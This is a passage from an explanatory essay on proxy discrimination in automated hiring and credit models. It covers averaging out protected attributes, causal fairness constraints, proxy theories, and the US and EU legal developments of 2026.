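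Access to the tool would not have settled the matter. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an audit that needs only the scoring system. It scores each application twice, once as submitted and once with the suspected proxies neutralised, and flags the decision if the result changes. Each flag therefore shows that the proxies changed the outcome, but the audit misses any proxy the auditor did not list. Applied to Amazon's tool, it would have caught the penalty for "women's" wherever it changed a decision, whichever of the three histories was true.

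An auditor who has only a model's outputs can still put an upper limit on the effect the model introduced along a given route. The size of the effect on the labels cannot be negative, so the introduced effect can be no larger than the effect on the predictions. For example, if gender moves a score by 0.1 points through hobbies, the introduced effect through hobbies is at most 0.1 points, whatever the labels were. If the effect on the predictions is large, the auditor needs the labels to tell how much of it the model introduced.

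## Ways to remove an introduced effect, and what each costs

The résumé model has an introduced effect because its developer left gender out. Including gender removes the effect, but the model then reproduces the reviewers' 2-point penalty for women. A developer can also train the model with gender and then average gender out of its scores. The table compares the three options by their average squared error against the reviewers' labels and against the fair score of 5.

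| Model | Scores | Effect through degree | Overall gap | Error against labels | Error against fair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits gender | Mathematics 5.6, statistics 4.4 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Uses gender | Men 6, women 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Trains with gender, then averages it out | Everyone 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Using gender gives the lowest error against the labels and averaging it out gives the highest, but the order reverses when error is measured against the fair score. The accuracy lost by averaging therefore matters only to someone who wants to reproduce what the reviewers did. In practice nobody knows the fair scores, so a developer can measure error only against the labels, which makes the fairest of these models look the worst.

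### Averaging gender out

The method that Pope and Sydnor proposed starts with a regression that includes the protected attribute, so that its influence does not move onto correlated features. To score someone, the developer then replaces that person's own value of the attribute with the population average, Ā:

Ŷ = α + βD + γĀ

In the résumé example, D is 1 for statistics and A is 1 for women, so α = 6, β = 0, γ = −2 and Ā = 0.5. Everyone gets 6 − 2 × 0.5 = 5. The developer needs to know the gender of the people in the training data, but not that of new applicants.

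Pope and Sydnor compared their method with banning contested variables, which loses more information. Suppose the reviewers value mathematics degrees at 5.5 and statistics degrees at 4.5, and adjust for gender as before. Without degree or gender, the model would have to give everyone a 5, with an average squared error of 1.85. If the model instead averages gender out, it scores mathematics degrees 5.5 and statistics degrees 4.5, and the error falls to 1. Women still score 0.6 lower on average because of their degrees, but the reviewers' preference for mathematics has the same effect on the labels, so the introduced effect is zero.

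Grabowicz and colleagues extended the idea to any kind of model under the name "marginal interventional mixture". If f(d, a) is the score from a model that receives both degree and gender, the new score is

Ŷ(d) = Σₐ f(d, a) × P(a)

The best predictor without gender instead uses the weights P(a | d), which give mathematics a score of 5.6. With the overall shares as weights, mathematics scores 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5. These weights are the same for every degree, so a degree no longer gains or loses points because of who tends to take it. Lindholm and colleagues use the same formula for insurance prices. In the loan example, the formula reduces the weight on zip code from r to zero.

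Other fixed weights would also remove the effect. Scoring everyone as a man would give everyone a 6, which leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the squared error from 1 to 2. The larger error would matter if the score set a price or a salary, but not if it were used only to rank people for a shortlist. Grabowicz and colleagues similarly criticize methods that use one group as the baseline, and show that in linear models the overall average is at least as accurate as any such baseline.

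Averaging can leave an introduced effect if the reviewers value a degree differently for men and women. In an earlier case, only women got an extra point for mathematics. Averaging gives both genders half a point for it, and the effect through degree is 0.30. The introduced effect is 0.30 with men as the baseline and −0.30 with women as the baseline, compared with 0.84 and 0.24 when the model omitted gender.

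The method also removes only the influence that training assigned to gender. The regularised model from the section on imperfect training assigned part of the gender penalty to degree, and averaging does not remove that part or its introduced effect of 0.13.

### When the feature is biased

In the music course, the labels are fair but the early test fails some able women. If the developer trains the model with gender and then averages its predictions over gender, everyone who passed the early test gets a prediction of 0.905 and everyone who failed gets 0.093. These predictions are almost the same as those of a model trained without gender, so the gap is again about 0.04.

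Here the model uses gender to correct a biased feature, and averaging removes that correction. This is clearer in the linear version, where a model given gender adds 4 points to each woman's prediction to offset the test's bias. Averaging would instead add 2 points to everyone's prediction, leaving women 4 points behind equally able men.

In both examples, men and women with the same features have different average labels. The difference comes from prejudice in the labels in one example and from bias in a feature in the other. A developer cannot identify the cause from the model's weight on gender and has to know how the data arose.

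Grabowicz and colleagues suggest correcting a feature before using it if the protected attribute has influenced it unfairly. For instance, if a loan applicant's salary reflects both skills and racial discrimination, a bank could model salary, average race out of that model, and only then predict the interest rate. They add that the applicant's employer is better placed to make this correction. In the linear music example, the correction would give each woman back her 5 marks. Correcting a pass/fail test is much harder because the course can't tell from a fail which women are able, so it would need a better test.

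### When a qualification is missing

In the version of the résumé example with fair reviewers, the labels depend on coding experience. These labels are now the right target, so predictions that deviate from them are worse.

| Features | Scores | Effect through degree | Direct effect of gender | Overall gap | Error against labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Mathematics 5.3, statistics 4.7 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
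| Degree, gender | Men 5.5, women 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Degree, gender averaged out | Everyone 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Degree, coding experience | 6 with experience, 4 without | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Averaging again removes the introduced effect, but it gives the same score to people who can code and people who cannot. Measuring coding experience also removes the effect, and it makes every score correct. The 1-point gap between men and women remains, as in the labels, because more of the men can code.

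This remedy requires finding out who can code, for example by giving applicants a test. An imperfect test would remove only part of the introduced effect. If it classified 90% of applicants correctly, whatever their gender and degree, the best predictor would score statistics graduates 0.23 below mathematics graduates with the same test result, instead of 0.6 below without the test. The introduced effect through degree would fall from 0.36 to 0.14.

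### Limiting only the unfair routes

Nabi and Shpitser, among others, limit the attribute's effect along routes that people consider unfair. Ashurst and colleagues warn that this can transfer the effect to a route that people consider fair. Suppose the original résumé model receives both degree and gender, but the developer requires that changing an applicant's gender alone never change the score. The most accurate model that meets this requirement omits gender. The direct effect falls from 2 to 0, but the effect through degree rises from 0 to 0.72, because degree is the best remaining predictor of the reviewers' penalty.

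A looser requirement is that the direct effect be zero on average. With men as the baseline, the most accurate model under this requirement gives all men 5.53, women with mathematics degrees 5.88 and women with statistics degrees 4.12. Switching gender from male to female while keeping the degree fixed therefore raises the scores of mathematicians and lowers those of statisticians, and these changes average to zero over the men's mix of degrees. The effect through degree is zero for men, but giving women the men's mix of degrees would raise their average score by 1.06.

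In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) prevent this by constraining acceptable routes as well. They apply their earlier test, which requires the effect on the prediction to equal the effect on the label. In the résumé example, both effects must then be zero, and the most accurate model that passes the test gives everyone a 5, as averaging does.

They also measure how much adding each constraint increases the model's loss. This increase depends on which constraints are already in place, so they average it over every order in which the constraints can be added. They train the constrained models with a penalty for violations, and search for the smallest penalty at which tests on separate data no longer detect a violation. With little data, these tests could miss a substantial violation, so the method could choose too small a penalty.

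Plečko and Bareinboim used 2018 census data to predict the salaries of US government employees. Removing the effect that gender has through family, education and work reduced accuracy the most. Removing the direct effect narrowed the gap between men and women the most per unit of accuracy lost. From this and two other datasets, they conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. But they measure accuracy against recorded outcomes. If some of the recorded salaries reflect discrimination, part of the measured loss comes only from no longer predicting that discrimination, as with the résumé labels.

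### Forcing the groups to be equal

Many standard methods instead require some statistic, such as the average prediction or the error rate, to be equal across groups. Suppose again that the reviewers value mathematics at 5.5 and statistics at 4.5. A model that receives only the degree must score both degrees equally to give men and women the same average, which erases the reviewers' preference. A model that also receives gender can keep the 1-point preference and add 0.6 points for women to offset the lower average score from their degrees. Averaging gender out keeps the preference and adds nothing for gender, so women's average score remains 0.6 points below men's.

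Grabowicz and colleagues tested several of these methods on simulated data, using logistic regression and measuring each feature's influence with SHAP. In the first simulation, described earlier, dropping the attribute increased the influence of a correlated feature. Equalising the groups' rates of positive predictions instead reduced that feature's influence below its role in the true decisions, and lowered accuracy.

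In another simulation, only one feature influenced the labels, and it was correlated with the attribute. Grabowicz and colleagues then increased the correlation between the attribute and a second, irrelevant feature. As that correlation grew, methods that enforced equality without using the attribute when making predictions gave the irrelevant feature more influence. This let them use the relevant feature more while still meeting the constraint. Similarly, a hiring model might offset men's higher scores on a coding test by taking points off everyone with a hobby that is more common among men, including women who have that hobby.

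Two other methods avoided most of these distortions by using the attribute directly. One reweighted the training data, and the other adjusted a finished model's predictions to balance its errors between groups. In the first simulation, both methods counteracted the discrimination and kept accuracy high. The second simulation had no discrimination, so the methods created a direct effect of the attribute and became less accurate than the averaging method.

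The researchers then used three real datasets: the COMPAS recidivism records, German credit records and US census data on income. They increased the racial bias in the recidivism data by removing 500 Black defendants who had not reoffended. Most of the group-parity methods produced smaller gaps than averaging did, but they were significantly less accurate. They also either responded to the protected attribute or changed the influence of at least one of the two features most correlated with it, which in the recidivism data were age and the number of prior offences.

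These comparisons somewhat favour averaging, because they measure whether a method preserves the features' influence, which averaging is designed to do. In the real data, nobody knows how much influence age or prior offences should have. If one of these features is itself biased, as the early music test is, preserving its influence is a mistake. The simulations are stronger evidence, because Grabowicz and colleagues knew the true role of each feature.

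### Lotteries instead of thresholds

When rounding causes the introduced effect, changing the features will not reliably remove it, but a lottery that accepts each applicant with a probability equal to their score can. In the earlier PhD example, a lottery would hire 35% of the women and 50% of the men, as in the labels. The effect through the PhD would be 10 percentage points, instead of 20 with rounding. With equal numbers of men and women, the share of wrong predictions would rise from 27% to 36%.

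The lottery would also bring back the 5-point direct penalty for women that is in the labels. A developer can remove this penalty by first averaging the scores over gender, which gives everyone without a PhD a score of 0.125 and everyone with one a score of 0.625. A lottery with these probabilities hires 37.5% of the women and 47.5% of the men, and the whole 10-point gap comes through the PhD. Without the lottery, rounding the averaged scores would still double the effect through the PhD.

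### Missing data and rare combinations

Averaging requires the protected attribute of the people in the training data. Xiang reports in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* that people working on fairness rarely have demographic data, except in areas where the law requires companies to collect it. Some companies avoid collecting it because they fear lawsuits.

One workaround is to guess the attribute, for instance from names, but even fairly good guesses leave much of the introduced effect in place. Suppose a developer guesses the gender of the résumé applicants with 90% accuracy for each degree, trains a model on degree and guessed gender, and then averages the guess out. The model gives mathematics 5.28 and statistics 4.72, so the effect through degree is 0.34, nearly half the original 0.72. Among people with the same guessed gender, those with a mathematics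 degree are still more likely to be men, so the model attributes to degree the part of gender's influence that the guesses miss.

Asking a sample of applicants for their gender would give more accurate data. A small sample might be enough, because the finished model does not need anyone's gender. But applicants who answer may differ from those who refuse.

Rare combinations of feature and attribute make introduced effects hard to measure, and they also make averaging less reliable. The averaged score for mathematics gives women's scores half the weight, however few women have mathematics degrees. If the labels vary at random with a standard deviation of 1 point, as in the earlier audit example, the 95% margin of error on the averaged score is about 0.25 points with 80 men and 20 women in mathematics, and 0.7 points with 98 men and 2 women.

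A regression with a single gender adjustment for all degrees can estimate it using data from less segregated degrees, but the scores will be wrong if the correct adjustment differs between degrees. If the only degrees were mathematics and statistics, and all the mathematicians were men and all the statisticians women, the data could not separate gender from degree, because a penalty on either would fit the labels equally well.

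### Using a protected attribute under US law

The remedies differ in whether and when the model needs applicants' gender. A model that corrects for a biased test needs every applicant's gender when it scores them. Averaging needs gender only in training, and if coding experience is measured, the model doesn't need gender.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since 1991, it has also barred employers from adjusting the results of employment-related tests, or using different cut-off scores, on any of these grounds. An employer who gave women extra points to offset a biased hiring test would clearly risk breaking this rule, even if the extra points made the predictions more accurate.

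The legal position of averaging is less clear, because the finished model gives the same score to men and women with the same degree, but its developer used gender to build it. Xiang writes that US anti-discrimination law strongly prefers decisions that are blind to protected attributes, while most technical methods for reducing bias need those attributes or proxies for them. Courts could therefore accept a biased model that omits gender and reject the method that would correct it. In 2019 the US housing department proposed protecting some models from liability if they did not rely on protected attributes or close substitutes, but it dropped this from the final rule in 2020.

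Xiang argues that causal reasoning could resolve the conflict. The statutes prohibit decisions made "because of" a protected attribute, so courts could distinguish using the attribute to cancel its influence from using it to treat people worse. This proposal is not settled law. The timing of a correction may also matter. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because of the race of the candidates who did well. But the Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to people of every race. An employer who adopts averaging before scoring anyone is therefore probably safer legally than one who switches models after seeing who would get the job.

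Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race or sex or to consider it in credit decisions. Mortgage lenders must collect this information for monitoring, but most other lenders don't have the records they would need to train a model using the attribute and then average it out.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed Regulation B's provisions on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programmes in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on July 21. According to a law firm's summary, Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule ends liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for disparate impact, meaning neutral practices that harm one group more than others. The CFPB had already begun to focus its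 enforcement on direct evidence of intentional discrimination. An introduced effect usually arises without intent, so lenders now have less reason under this Act to look for one. They still have some reason to look, because disparate-impact liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws (Mondaq, *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*).

Special-purpose credit programmes allowed lenders to consider group membership openly to reach people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, concludes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the new rule practically eliminates these programmes for for-profit lenders. Opponents are suing over the rule in the District of Columbia and in Massachusetts, where two organisations that the Center helps to represent filed suit on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration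 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

### Using sensitive data under the EU AI Act

European data-protection law treats ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation as "special categories" of personal data, which organisations may process only on limited grounds. An employer who wanted to average ethnic origin out of a résumé model would need one of those grounds. Gender and age are not special categories, so averaging them out would require only an ordinary legal basis for using the data.

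The EU AI Act originally provided such a basis in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems, which include many systems for recruitment and credit scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted on July 8 and now in force, added Article 4a, which extends the basis to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The regulation's preamble justifies this by noting that bias can also come from the way an organisation uses a system, and from systems outside the high-risk class. It gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits.

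The permission applies only where processing the data is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. One condition is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective, according to the text reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data*. The preamble keeps the safeguards of Article 10(5), under which developers must restrict access to the data, must not pass it to others, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

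These conditions suit averaging, since the developer can delete the attribute after training. They also allow an audit for introduced effects if nothing less intrusive would work. They fit poorly with a model that needs each applicant's ethnic origin throughout its use. Article 4a is an exception only to data-protection law. If an employer scores applicants differently because of their ethnic origin, EU equality law can still treat that as direct discrimination, even if the purpose was to correct a biased test.

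## When an introduced effect counts as discrimination

Showing that an introduced effect is wrong takes an argument beyond measuring it. Letting gender influence a score through degree is usually justified on the grounds that degrees matter for the job, but this justifies only as much influence as a degree's relevance produces. The reviewers gave both degrees the same credit, but the model scores statistics 1.2 points below mathematics, so an employer cannot defend the difference by saying that degrees are relevant. Ashurst and colleagues therefore describe gender's effect on the score through degree as greater than its effect on the labels through degree justifies.

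This argument relies on the labels to show how much a degree matters, and reviewers can be wrong about that. If mathematics really prepared people 1.2 points better for the job, the model's scores would be right by luck, and its introduced effect would still be 0.72. If reviewers undervalued statistics because they thought of it as a women's subject, a model that copied them exactly would have no introduced effect. Judging the model also requires evidence about the job. Ashurst and colleagues claim only that an introduced effect helps people judge whether a feature is a harmful proxy.

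### What makes a feature a proxy

Kilbertus and colleagues classify variables before measuring anything. If people treat degree as a resolving variable, gender may influence the score through it to any extent. If they treat it as a proxy, the model's scores must stay the same whatever degree an intervention assigns. In the earlier case, the reviewers value mathematics at 5.5 and statistics at 4.5, while the model gives them 6.1 and 3.9. The model's scores are acceptable if degree is a resolving variable. If it is a proxy, the two scores must be equal, which removes even the reviewers' own preference. A ban on introduced effects would allow the reviewers' 1-point preference but not the 1.2 points the model adds.

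*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) offers a test based on prediction. It defines proxy discrimination as a kind of disparate impact in which a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful at least partly because of that harm, whether or not anyone intends this.

In their example, a life insurer's AI charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic tests for cancer risk. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry gene variants that raise cancer risk. Membership would probably stop predicting claims if the model included genetic risk, so it is a proxy for genetic information. It is probably not a proxy for race, even if most of the people who pay more are African American, because it would predict claims equally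 well in a model that included race.

By this test, the degree in the résumé example is a proxy for gender, because it predicts nothing among people of the same gender. The earlier loan example is less clear. Education accounts for a 35-point difference in predicted default, and 5 of those points come from its correlation with group membership, which would satisfy "at least in part".

Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, reads Prince and Schwarcz more narrowly, as requiring that all of a feature's predictive power come from the protected trait. Her paper addresses what the philosopher Gabrielle Johnson calls the hard proxy problem, the question of what connection makes one trait a proxy for another. She groups the existing answers into three accounts.

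The statistical account includes the test that Prince and Schwarcz propose. Johnson defends the historical account, on which a feature is a proxy if it picks out certain people because of past discrimination against their group. The intentional account requires that someone chose the feature in order to select by the protected trait. The US Supreme Court took this view in a 1979 case about a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans, 97.7% of whom were men. It held that the preference would count as sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of that effect.

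The table applies these accounts to the Facebook group, to a bank whose algorithm uses zip codes but has no racial data, and to the statistics degree. Hellman discusses the first two cases.

| Account | Facebook group | Zip code | Statistics degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical, on Hellman's reading | Proxy | Not a proxy, because it also predicts wealth and income | Proxy |
| Historical | Probably not | Proxy | Depends on why women choose statistics |
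| Intentional | Not a proxy | Not a proxy | Not a proxy |

Hellman thinks each account matches one way people use the word "proxy", so usage cannot settle which is right. People want to know whether to treat a decision based on the feature as if it were based on the protected trait. If they should, she calls the feature a normative proxy. The answer depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some traits and not others. Machine-learning systems can use normative proxies if it is enough that the trait causes the different treatment, but they will almost never do so if people discriminate only when they take a trait as their own reason for acting.

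Hellman takes the second view. She also holds that race and sex deserve protection because treating people differently on those grounds is more likely to demean them, so a normative proxy must carry a similar social meaning. Attendance at Wellesley, a women's college, qualifies because rejecting its graduates expresses much the same thing as rejecting women. Zip code is a less clear case, but the history of redlining makes it plausible that it qualifies too.

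A statistics degree would probably fail Hellman's test, since few people see it as a sign of being a woman. So would an obscure combination of features that deprived women of just as many interviews. Her account therefore suits people who think discrimination is wrong because it demeans. An introduced effect matters more to people who object to the lost opportunities.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

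Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim interpret the ban on disparate treatment as a ban on direct effects. Gender has no direct effect on the résumé model's predictions because the model never receives gender as an input.

A disparate impact claim could cover the effect through degree. If the employer interviews the 100 applicants with the highest scores, only 20 will be women, although women are half of the applicants. The employer could then defend the practice as a business necessity by showing that it serves a legitimate business purpose. Under the traditional test, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

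An introduced effect would help the plaintiff here because it shows that the reviewers' view of the degrees does not explain the 0.72-point gap. The employer also has an alternative that removes the gap, which is to average gender out of the model. The employer could reply that averaging makes the model less accurate, but that matters only if the employer's legitimate purpose is to reproduce the reviewers' scores rather than to find good applicants.

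### Capping proxy power

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) proposes numerical tests for such disputes. Its basic rule is to drop a proxy if the model is equally accurate without it. In one example, an employer uses an algorithm to choose 100 people by their expected contribution to profit. With undergraduate major as an input, the algorithm picks 60 men and 40 women. Without it, the algorithm picks 50 of each, and projected profit is $20 million either way. The employer would struggle to show that it needs to use the major.

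The rule takes the employer's goal as given. If the goal is to match the reviewers' scores, dropping the degree makes the résumé model less accurate, so the rule would let the employer keep the degree.

Fagan suggests a cap on proxy power when it is hard to tell which of two models discriminates less. An analyst can measure proxy power by adding the protected trait to the model's features and seeing how much the share of the outcome's variation they explain rises. Fagan gives 5 percentage points as a possible cap and expects courts and developers to adjust it with experience.

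This measure works badly in the résumé example. Degree explains 36% of the variation in the reviewers' scores, and adding gender raises the share to 100%, an increase of 64 percentage points. If 99% of the people with each degree were of one gender, degree alone would explain 96%, and adding gender would contribute only 4 percentage points. The model would pass the cap, although its introduced effect would be 1.92 of the original 2 points. The increase measures how much gender explains beyond the features, so it is smallest when the features best substitute for gender.

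Fagan warns that the measure can mislead in some contexts. He also describes a rougher measure that combines a feature's correlation with the protected trait and the feature's importance to the prediction. This rougher measure would rise as the degrees became more segregated. Courts could also cap the introduced effect itself if they could obtain the labels.

### Weak and strong business necessity

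Plečko and Bareinboim also define two standards for whether rounding a score into a decision may enlarge the attribute's effect along a route that business necessity covers. Both keep the earlier requirement that the attribute's effect on the score along the route equal its effect on the outcome. Under weak business necessity, rounding must add nothing to that effect, while under strong business necessity it may add any amount. If business necessity doesn't cover a route, neither the score nor the rounding may carry any effect along it.

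In the earlier PhD example, gender's effect through the PhD was 10 percentage points in past decisions and 20 after rounding. Only the strong standard allows this increase. The hiring test is more extreme, because rounding turns a gap of 1.2 points into one of 60. If a qualification justifies only as much influence as its relevance produces, the weak standard fits better.

The weak standard also forbids rounding that shrinks an effect. If an employer sets the threshold so low that everyone gets the job, the effect through the PhD disappears, but the model fails because rounding changed the effect by 10 points. A regulator who cared only about amplification could set an upper limit instead. (The audit procedure that Plečko and Bareinboim print would forbid rounding from adding anything under the strong standard too. This contradicts their definitions and is probably a misprint.)

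### US enforcement in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules, but the rules remain in Title VII. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) were unconstitutional. According to *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, the guidelines pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination and could make them liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent.

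The opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains. Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII, and state-law claims survive, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

The opinion would also make claims harder to win. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that an employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and offer an alternative that serves the employer equally well. Evidence of an introduced effect could help plaintiffs prove causation, but an employer could easily argue that using degrees is rational.

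The EEOC rescinded two nearly 40-year-old documents on June 30 (Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, 2026). It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The Federal Trade Commission, which investigated insurance scores as possible proxies in 2007, has given up disparate-impact cases too (Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). Employers now have to decide whether to keep testing their hiring tools for unintentional bias, and the Justice Department's opinion complicates that decision (Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, 2026).

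Deliberately choosing neutral features to help a disadvantaged group is also legally risky. Hellman quotes a July 2025 memorandum in which the attorney general told recipients of federal funds that neutral criteria are unlawful if they act as proxies and were adopted to advantage or disadvantage a protected group.

The Supreme Court may soon say more about what evidence such claims need. On October 19 it agreed to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Maryland (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). Parents say that the district designed a race-neutral admissions policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian American students. The suit originally failed because Asian American students' share of the places was at least as large as their share of the applications. The justices will decide whether a group must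 show disproportionate harm to prove that a neutral policy intentionally discriminates. An introduced effect does not require intent, but the case raises a similar question about whether group totals can settle a claim.

### Accurate scores, higher scores and men who lose

An employer could argue that the résumé model makes no error that needs correcting, because it is meant to predict the reviewers' scores and its average prediction for each degree exactly matches their average score. On this view, if the reviewers are prejudiced, the employer should address that with the reviewers.

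But this defence would excuse open discrimination too. A model that used gender and predicted 6 for men and 4 for women would match every label exactly. As Hellman points out, the law restricts the use of race and sex even when they predict the outcome.

The defence is stronger when the labels are fair and the employer cannot find out who can code, because some errors are then unavoidable. Even so, using the degree as a stand-in for gender puts part of the burden of the missing information on people who chose a subject that mostly women study.

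Every woman in the original example also scores higher with the model than she did with the human reviewers, which counts in the model's favour. If the only choice is between the model and the reviewers, an employer who cares about fairness to women should use the model. But the improvement comes from withholding gender, which removes the direct penalty. The lower score for statistics is a separate effect, which the developer can also remove by averaging gender out.

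The improvement also depends on the reviewers' bias. In the version with fair reviewers, 25 of the 100 women can code, and the model scores all of them below their labels, by 1.18 points on average. It scores the 75 men who can code an average of 0.82 points below their labels.

A third objection is that the model does not penalise anyone for being a woman, because men who studied statistics get the same low score as women who did.

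Any imperfect proxy affects some people outside the group. A bank that refuses loans to a mostly Black neighbourhood also turns away its white residents, and the insurer in the Facebook example overcharges members who do not carry the gene variants. The model marks statistics down because the reviewers marked women down. If men had made up 80% of the statisticians, it would have marked statistics up. Men who studied statistics are also harmed, but women are disadvantaged as a group because more of them studied it.

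### Whether gender is a separable cause

Causal tests for discrimination imagine switching a person's race and leaving everything else about them the same. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2018), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued that race is not a separate property that can be switched on its own, because it consists partly of the social relations that the tests hold fixed.

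The same argument applies to gender. If part of being a woman in some society is being steered towards certain subjects, it is unclear what degree a man "would have chosen as a woman". Hellman describes a related view from the philosopher Lily Hu, who holds that some of the correlations machine learning finds with being Black reveal what it is, socially, to be Black.

An auditor can avoid part of the problem by switching the degree instead of gender, as Grabowicz and colleagues do in their definition of induced discrimination. This comparison uses gender only to sort people into groups, but it still assumes that degree can vary while gender stays the same. Kohler-Hausmann's argument could also count against that assumption.

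Even if the objection is right, it does not justify the model's penalty for studying statistics. If studying statistics were part of what it is to be a woman, the penalty would be closer to disparate treatment. Hellman similarly argues that the law should treat an employer's refusal to hire wheelchair users as disability discrimination, whether wheelchair use is a proxy for disability or part of it. The objection is a more serious problem for the figure of 0.72, which depends on switching gender along a single route.

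### When causal fairness rules backfire

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and Their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) shows that when decision-makers must satisfy causal definitions of fairness, there is almost always an alternative policy that everyone who shares certain broad aims would prefer. For example, a college that followed such a definition could usually have admitted a class that was both better prepared and more diverse. One prominent definition would require the college to admit every applicant with the same probability.

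The result does not directly apply to introduced effects, because measuring an effect does not restrict anyone's decisions. An auditor can report an introduced effect of 0.72 and leave the employer to decide how to respond. But a ban on introduced effects would restrict decisions. It would be looser than a rule that allows no effect, since it permits effects as large as those in the labels, but it could have the same drawback.

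Suppose that, in the hiring test, 100 men and 100 women apply for 100 jobs, and the employer wants to hire people who will pass the test and also wants to hire women. With men as the baseline, a ban on introduced effects through degree means that the hiring rates of male mathematicians and male statisticians can differ by at most 2 percentage points. Under the ban, the best policy that hires 51 women selects an average of 50.2 people who pass. Without the ban, the employer could hire 52 women and 48 male mathematicians, and expect 50.4 of the 100 hires to pass.

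The difference is small here, and both policies choose partly by gender, which US law would probably forbid. But the example shows that a ban can leave an employer with fewer women and fewer qualified people. People who judge a policy only by whom it hires have a good reason to reject such a ban. That reason is weaker for people who think it wrong in itself to mark down a degree because women take it, since they may accept a slightly worse set of hires to avoid doing so.
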